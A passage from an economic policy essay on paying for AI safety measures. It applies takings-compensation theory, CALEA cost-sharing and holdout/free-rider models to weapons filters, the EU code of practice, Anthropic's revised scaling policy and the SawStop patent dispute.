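| Nothing | $78 million | No | 0 |
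| $40 million | $94 million | No | 0 |
| $100 million, its full cost | $118 million | Yes | Loss of $22 million |
| $130 million, the full value | $130 million | Yes | Loss of $22 million |

Any payment above $55 million would be enough to make the company build the system. Refusing to pay would not stop worthwhile projects. If the chance of a ban were only 10%, the system's expected value would be $117 million, and the company would build it without a promise of compensation.

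Full compensation does more harm if the company could have made its system safer. Suppose $10 million of extra safety work would cut the chance of a ban from 40% to 10%. A company that expected no compensation would do the work, because it would then spend $110 million to earn an expected $117 million. A company promised full compensation would skip the work to save the $10 million. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

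Paying nothing has a weakness too. Blume and colleagues found that neither full nor zero payment is generally efficient if an owner's choices can influence the government's decision. Suppose a system would cause $150 million of harm if it proved dangerous and stayed in use, and officials ban a dangerous system only if the harm exceeds its value. They would ban the system if it were worth $130 million. But the company could spend another $30 million building it into its customers' work, raising its value to $155 million. Officials would then leave it running even if it proved dangerous.

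Without compensation, the company would make $25 million this way, while society would lose an expected $35 million. Promising full compensation would remove the reason to entrench the system, because the company would make $30 million from the simpler version, but society would still lose $22 million. Making the company pay for the harm its system causes would work better than either rule, because the company would then expect to lose money on either version.

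*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) concludes, to the contrary, that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. In its model, however, the landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires. That assumption may suit a small town voting to create a park, but it suits AI poorly because a developer that receives $130 million will pay only a tiny share of the taxes that fund it.

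### Paying part of the cost for systems already in use

A new rule may also cover systems that companies built under the old rules. Suppose a law requires every AI agent to keep logs in a standard form. Building this logging into a new agent costs $1 million, but adding it to an agent already in use costs $10 million. The company faces the extra $9 million because the law came after it built the agent, and it can no longer avoid that cost by designing the agent differently. If such companies get no help, legislators may be tempted to exempt existing systems, including many that people rely on.

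It would be a mistake for the government to pay the whole cost. If a slower method could do the job for $6 million, a company that expected full reimbursement would have no reason to use it. If the government paid half, the slower method would save the company $2 million. Under full reimbursement, developers would also learn to leave out safeguards until the government offered to pay for them. Similarly, if every system released before the law took effect qualified for money, companies would rush weak systems into service. Setting the cut-off at the date the bill was introduced would prevent most of that.

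Congress divided costs this way in 1994, when police feared that digital telephone networks would stop their wiretaps from working. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) required telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered taps. Congress authorised $500 million to upgrade equipment that the companies had installed by 1 January 1995. Older equipment that the government did not pay to upgrade counted as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it.

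Telephone companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. They could ask the Federal Communications Commission to find that compliance was not reasonably achievable. If it did, the government had to pay or excuse them. In 2006 the commission confirmed that companies had to pay for equipment installed after the cut-off date. By then it had extended the law to broadband and some internet telephone services.

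The public money achieved less than Congress had hoped. The FBI spent much of it on software licences from the manufacturers of telephone switches, so that telephone companies could use the wiretap software for free. This was sensible, for the same reason that one developer can often build a filter more cheaply than 200 operators each building their own. But in 2004 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the government had spent or committed nearly $450 million, while the FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches had the software turned on. Its estimates for mobile switches were higher, at about 50% for older ones and 90% for newer ones. The gap between older and newer mobile switches suggests that requiring a feature in new equipment is easier than paying to add it later.

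An AI law could use a similar cutoff date to divide costs, but it should release the money only after an inspector has confirmed that the measure works. At least where the danger is severe, it should not treat older systems as compliant just because the government hasn't paid. An old telephone switch that can't support a wiretap hampers a police investigation, but an old model that explains how to make nerve agents could help someone kill people before Congress approves the money.

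### Which AI measures have the best claim

Public money is easiest to justify when the government uses a company's resources against dangers the company did not create, and hardest to justify when the company is making its own new product safe.

| Measure | Who should pay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer lends computers to a federal laboratory or tests its rivals' models | Government, in full | The developer is providing a public service |
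| A state agency inspects developers for Congress | Federal government, at a price the state accepts | The state did not create the danger and can refuse |
| Officials shut down a model that proves to be safe | Government, for the developer's loss | Payment does not reward a dangerous product |
| A company adds logs to a system already in use | Company and government together | Much of the cost comes from the timing of the law |
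| An independent laboratory tests frontier models every year | Developers, through a common fee | Their models create the need for the test |
| A company builds a filter or kill switch into a new system | Company | It can plan for the cost or choose not to sell the product |

The common fee would work like the gun tax that Hills mentions, and it would let the state, not the developers, choose the laboratory.

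Compensation for a mistaken shutdown is harder to design. In the investment example, payment did harm because it rewarded the company for building something dangerous. Congress could avoid that by paying only if later testing cleared the model, for example by showing that it did not give out weapons instructions. A developer that lost three months' sales over a false alarm would then recover its lost profit. The money should come from general funds, because officials might hesitate in an emergency if each mistake reduced their own department's budget.

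No test can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so compensation would have to depend only on whether the model posed the danger named in the order. It would be reasonable to make the developer prove that it did not, since the developer knows the model best. Some developers with safe models would fail to prove this and go unpaid, but the alternative is to pay some whose models were dangerous.

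For small operators, the government could buy one good filter and let everyone use it for free, which would often cost less than having each operator build its own. A free filter is also harder to abuse than a cash subsidy, because no operator could get more money by making its system more dangerous. The law would still have to require operators to turn the filter on, as the FBI's experience with free wiretap software suggests.

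## How holdouts affect compliance

A developer may refuse a government's offer to pay for a safety measure, and the right response depends on why it refuses. A holdout wants to be paid more than consenting would cost it. A free rider would rather benefit from safety that others pay for. Another developer may object to the measure so strongly that no reasonable payment would change its mind.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) use an imaginary tract of land, Guidacres, to show how refusals can block a good bargain. A thousand people each own a parcel worth $8,000 to them, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to turn the land into a park. Everyone could gain from a sale. But some owners may hold out for more than $10,000 each because they guess that there is an extra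 $2 million to share. Some residents may also free-ride, saying the park is worth nothing to them in the hope that their neighbours will pay for it.

*Holdouts and Free Riders* (Cohen 1991) compares the two problems informally, and *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli 2009) models them as simple games. Free riding is a problem among buyers, and the usual remedy is a tax that makes everyone pay, whereas holding out is a problem among sellers, and the remedy is a forced sale at a fair price.

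Calabresi and Melamed also describe an owner called Taney who asks $12,000 for his parcel, perhaps because he is sentimentally attached to it. A holdout might ask the same amount, so the price alone does not show whether an owner is bluffing. But if the park became worth twice as much to the town, a holdout would ask for more, while Taney's price would stay the same. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms resembled Taney's position more than a holdout's, because the company offered to help the department change suppliers and did not ask for a higher price.

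### Five developers and one filter

Suppose a government wants five developers to run a weapons filter that costs each of them $8 million a year. The filters are worth $100 million a year to the public, but only if all five developers run one, because a poisoner would use whichever model had no filter. The total cost is $40 million, so the public would gain $60 million.

The government negotiates with each developer separately, and four agree to run the filter for $8 million each. Those four filters are worthless without the fifth, so the last developer can demand up to $68 million, what remains of the full set's $100 million value after the government has paid the others $32 million. Every developer can see that the last to agree can get the most money. If all five demand $68 million, the total is $340 million for something worth $100 million, and the deal fails.

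Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, similarly define the holdout problem as one that arises when a buyer wants something only as a whole and many people own the pieces. If every owner has a full right to refuse, adding more owners eventually ends all trade.

Holdouts can also delay a deal without preventing it. In Miceli's game, a buyer wants to combine two parcels that have different owners. Suppose each parcel is worth $10 million alone, combining them adds $6 million, and a delay costs $2 million.

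| | Other owner sells now | Other owner waits |
|---|---|---|
| I sell now | I get $13 million | I get $10 million |
| I wait | I get $16 million | I get $12 million |

Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and get $12 million each, although they would have got $13 million each if both had sold immediately. If the delay held up a weapons filter, the public would bear most of the harm.

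A mandate solves the problem because no developer can earn more by refusing. If the government orders all five developers to run the filter and pays each $8 million, it spends $40 million and the public gains $60 million. Calabresi and Melamed call this a liability rule, under which someone can take a thing by paying a price that an outsider sets. Under a property rule, the owner must agree to the price. An unpaid mandate would also end the holdout, but the developers would bear the $40 million. The threat of a later order may be enough, since a developer that expects to receive only its costs next year has no reason to wait.

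The weakness of a liability rule is that the official may set the wrong price. If one developer's true cost were $30 million, a payment of $8 million would leave it $22 million worse off. If its true cost were $70 million, the five filters would cost $102 million in total and the government should drop the plan, but an official who assumed $8 million would go ahead.

### When one refusal matters less

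Now suppose each developer's measure is worth $20 million whatever the others do. A rule that stops coding agents from deleting customers' files might work like this, because each company protects its own customers. If one developer refuses, the public loses $20 million in benefits and saves $8 million in costs. The other four measures still bring $80 million in benefits at a cost of $32 million. No developer can demand more than $20 million, and even if all five got that much, the public would break even and all the measures would go ahead.

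Free riding can still be a problem. Suppose the $20 million benefit from each developer's measure goes to the industry itself, because the measure prevents scandals that would hurt all five developers equally. A developer that adopts the measure then pays $8 million and gets back only $4 million, so none adopts it voluntarily. If all five had to adopt it, each would gain $20 million and come out $12 million ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this kind of situation, in which each party's incentive not to contribute threatens something that would benefit the group.

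The government may also need only one supplier. If five laboratories can each test models for $8 million, one that asks for $68 million will lose the contract to one that asks for $9 million. If the laboratory with the lowest costs spends $8 million and its nearest rival would spend $11 million, it can charge just under $11 million.

| What the government needs | Benefit lost if one party refuses | Most that one party can demand |
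|---|---|---|
| All five developers | $100 million | $68 million |
| As many of the five as possible | $20 million | $20 million |
| Any one of five laboratories | None | Just under the next-best price |

A real weapons filter falls between the first two cases. Some poisoners won't discover that one developer has no filter, and its model may be too weak to help those who do. If four filters were worth $50 million without the fifth, the last developer could demand at most $50 million.

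### Do holdouts justify commands?

Hills argues that Congress should buy states' help instead of ordering it, and uses a similar distinction to answer the worry that states will hold out. Before the New Deal, the Supreme Court reserved the regulation of manufacturing to the states. To buy the right to set factory standards, Congress would have needed every state's consent, since factories could move to any state that refused. Hills compares this to a developer trying to buy fifty parcels from fifty strategic owners.

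Buying a state's help with enforcement is much easier, because federal staff can do the work in any state that declines, and one state's refusal doesn't affect enforcement in the others. The federal alternative also limits how much a state can charge.

States also face more competition than they appear to, because cities, counties, universities and charities all seek federal money. When a Vermont sheriff refused to run the handgun checks required by the Brady Act, the state's public safety department volunteered to do them. Voters may also punish politicians who turn money away. Virginia's governor declined federal education grants in the 1990s, suffered politically and eventually reversed the decision.

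Hills admits that federal staff could not realistically replace some services, such as local schools, but argues that the federal government probably should not be involved in a field where it has no experience. That answer is less convincing in an emergency, when state police may be the only ones who can reach a dangerous model's servers in time. With no competitor, the state could set whatever price it wanted unless it had agreed to terms beforehand.

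Hills's reasoning favours commands to AI developers when a safety measure works only if everyone adopts it. If one developer refuses, neither federal staff nor another developer can take its place, so the government is like the buyer who needs all fifty parcels. The same reasoning favours buying tests when laboratories compete to provide them. Miceli similarly concludes that the government should compel people to fund the police through taxes but not to serve as officers, because plenty of people are willing to be hired.

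### Companies that refused the EU code

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models shows that refusing to sign can have little effect on a company's legal duties. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

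The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 other signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

All of these companies must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that does not follow the code must show compliance another way. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. The law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while the Commission has announced stricter checks on those that don't.

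Meta was not a holdout, because no other company needed its signature and it did not ask for payment. It gave reasons of principle for not signing, though it may also have expected its own method of proving compliance to cost less than the code's.

The Commission began using its enforcement powers within a month of getting them. On 29 August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. It also questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, or evaluate the company's model if the answers are inadequate.

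Some of those 30 companies were probably free riders that hoped nobody would check, while others may not have understood the rules. A formal request works on both, because it tells confused companies what to do and makes it riskier for free riders to stay silent.

The United States government can also make enforcement harder for the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That seems right, since companies will take little notice of a penalty if they expect the Commission to back down.

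### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make promises alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

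Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats AI risk as a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused and the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

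In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether its models had crossed a danger level. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- The federal government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A report from RAND, a research institute, calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

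Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its more ambitious safety goals are public but not binding.

Other promises now depend on competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will match their safety and delay its own models until it does. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a model.

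Anthropic is not a holdout here either, because it isn't asking anyone to pay for its consent. It is more like a developer that will spend $8 million on a filter if the other four do the same. Its reasoning is sound for measures that do no good unless everyone adopts them. But a pause by one developer does some good, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. Anthropic has kept its weapons filters, which suggests it also thinks some measures are worth taking alone. Its argument is stronger for a pause than for the filters, because by pausing it could lose most of its influence while a rival released a similar model a few months later.

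Conditional promises can also leave all five developers waiting, if each promises to act once it has strong evidence that the others will and none can inspect the others. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the evidence was strong enough. A mandate with inspections would solve both problems. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar, in which outside bodies decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are adequate.

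### Foreign developers and downloadable models

The United States has little legal power over a foreign company that publishes its model weights and earns no money in the country. Anyone can download these models and remove their refusals, so how much this matters depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

Suppose every developer of a closed model ran a perfect filter, and the best downloadable models were six months behind. The filters would then block access to a new dangerous ability for about six months, until downloadable models caught up. The delay could be shorter or longer for weapons-related abilities, because a model that lags in general performance may not lag equally in chemistry.

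A delay of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies could use the time to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. A nerve agent is just as poisonous six months later, so the delay helps only if governments use it to prepare, for example by tightening controls on ingredients.

A weapons filter loses much of its value when one capable model lacks it. Developers often argue that American rules are pointless if Chinese companies can ignore them, and for such filters the objection is serious. It is weak for a crisis hotline for teenagers or a shutdown switch, because each company that adopts one makes its own system safer even if others don't.

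Like an order, a bargain with such a developer has to come before publication, because no payment can bring back copies people have already downloaded.

### When the mandate creates the holdout

A mandate can end one holdout and create another if a single company owns the technology needed to comply. This was a central worry in a long American dispute over table saws. Gass, a patent attorney and physicist, developed a system that stops a saw blade when it touches skin. He tried to license it to saw makers, but most thought it too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. He founded his own company, SawStop, and campaigned for laws requiring the technology.

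The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on a rule in October 2011 and proposed one in May 2017. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, representing a finger, that approached the blade at one metre per second (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal set a performance standard, so saw makers could in theory use any technology that met it. In practice, their choice depended on whether anyone could meet the standard without infringing SawStop's patents.

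Suppose a company makes $100 profit on each saw. It can normally turn down a patent licence that costs more than the safety feature is worth to its customers. But if a rule requires the feature and only one technology works, the company must buy the licence or stop selling saws, so the patent owner can demand almost the whole $100.

In 2023 the CPSC published a revised proposal. According to a statement in the CPSC's meeting records, one commissioner objected that basic questions remained unanswered and wrote to SawStop and to Felder, another manufacturer, to ask for more information about their patents. Industry Today reported that SawStop responded to the proposed rule by promising to give one key patent to the public on the day a rule took effect.

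In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for patent infringement. Feldman and Dziak (2024) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that the agency's staff had named Felder's technology as a potential competitor to SawStop's. They saw the lawsuit as evidence that SawStop meant to use its many patents to act as a "gatekeeper". SawStop was entitled to defend its patents, but the lawsuit showed why giving up only one patent might not be enough.

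The CPSC (2025) announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally withdrew it on 29 September, almost 14 years after the rulemaking began. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* reports that Feldman, by then the agency's chairman, said rules that reduced competition or consumer choice without reasonably advancing safety were no longer priorities. That matches his complaint about SawStop. But the agency withdrew several unrelated proposals at the same time, including one on aerosol dusters, so the patents were probably not the only reason for the withdrawal.

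Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring every AI developer to adopt a safeguard that one company has shown to be workable. A regulator that did this could face the same problem, because the company might hold a patent or be the only one that knew how to build the safeguard well. The regulator should therefore settle the price and terms of access before it issues the rule, while it can still choose another measure.

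### Remedies for refusal

Governments can respond to refusals in several ways, and each changes what a company gains by refusing.

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to refuse | Where it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for consent | Encourages each company to ask for more if all must agree | Measures that need everyone |
| Order with payment of costs | Removes any gain from bargaining | Companies with unusually high costs |
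| Penalty | Makes refusal cost more than compliance | Companies beyond the law's reach, or small fines |
| Loss of market access | Makes refusal cost the company its local sales | Free downloadable models |
| Compulsory licence | Stops a technology owner from blocking its rivals | Know-how that nobody has written down |
| Minimum-participation clause | Makes free riding riskier but can create holdouts | Agreements that need every party |

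Some forms of voluntary payment are less open to abuse. Kominers and Weyl would fix each seller's share of the buyer's payment in advance and add a tax that makes each seller take account of its effect on the others. In the filter example, the government might offer $75 million for all five filters and give each developer $15 million. No developer could raise its share by asking for more. But a developer with a strong objection could still refuse, so a government that can issue orders has little reason to rely on such a scheme for a weapons filter.

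The expected penalty has to exceed the cost of complying, but it does not have to match what a holdout hopes to gain. If the government refuses to bargain, the demand for $68 million is worthless, and the developer saves only $8 million by leaving the filter off. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of being caught, a fine above $32 million is enough.

Blocking market access is a stronger threat against foreign companies that sell their services. The Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer that earns $50 million a year there would be foolish to give that up to avoid spending $8 million on a filter. But the developer can also threaten to leave, which would take away a product that schools and hospitals rely on. That threat is weaker if customers can easily switch to a rival.

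A compulsory licence applies a liability rule to technology. Other companies may use the technology without the owner's consent if they pay a reasonable fee. The US Clean Air Act lets a federal court order such a licence when a company needs a patent to meet certain emission standards and has no reasonable alternative, and competition would otherwise be reduced. An AI law could include a similar clause, which would have answered the main worry about SawStop. The fee must still be high enough that companies keep inventing safeguards. For know-how, the law might also have to require the owner to train its rivals' engineers for a fee.

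A minimum-participation clause delays everyone's duties until enough parties have joined. For example, there might be five developers, and a safety measure might cost the developer that adopts it $8 million and bring $4 million to each of the five. If the clause requires three members and only three join, each member comes out $4 million ahead, and none wants to leave because the agreement would collapse. The two outsiders get $12 million each without paying anything.

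If the clause requires all five developers to sign, none can free ride, and each would gain $12 million. But each can also block the agreement, so the last to sign could demand up to $48 million from the other four, their entire combined gain. A government can avoid this among its own companies by ordering all five to take part.

No authority can give such an order to every country. An agreement on weapons filters would need both the United States and China, because both have developers whose models are close to the frontier. Either country could therefore hold out. The agreement could start without countries whose developers are years behind, as long as they had to join before their models became dangerous.
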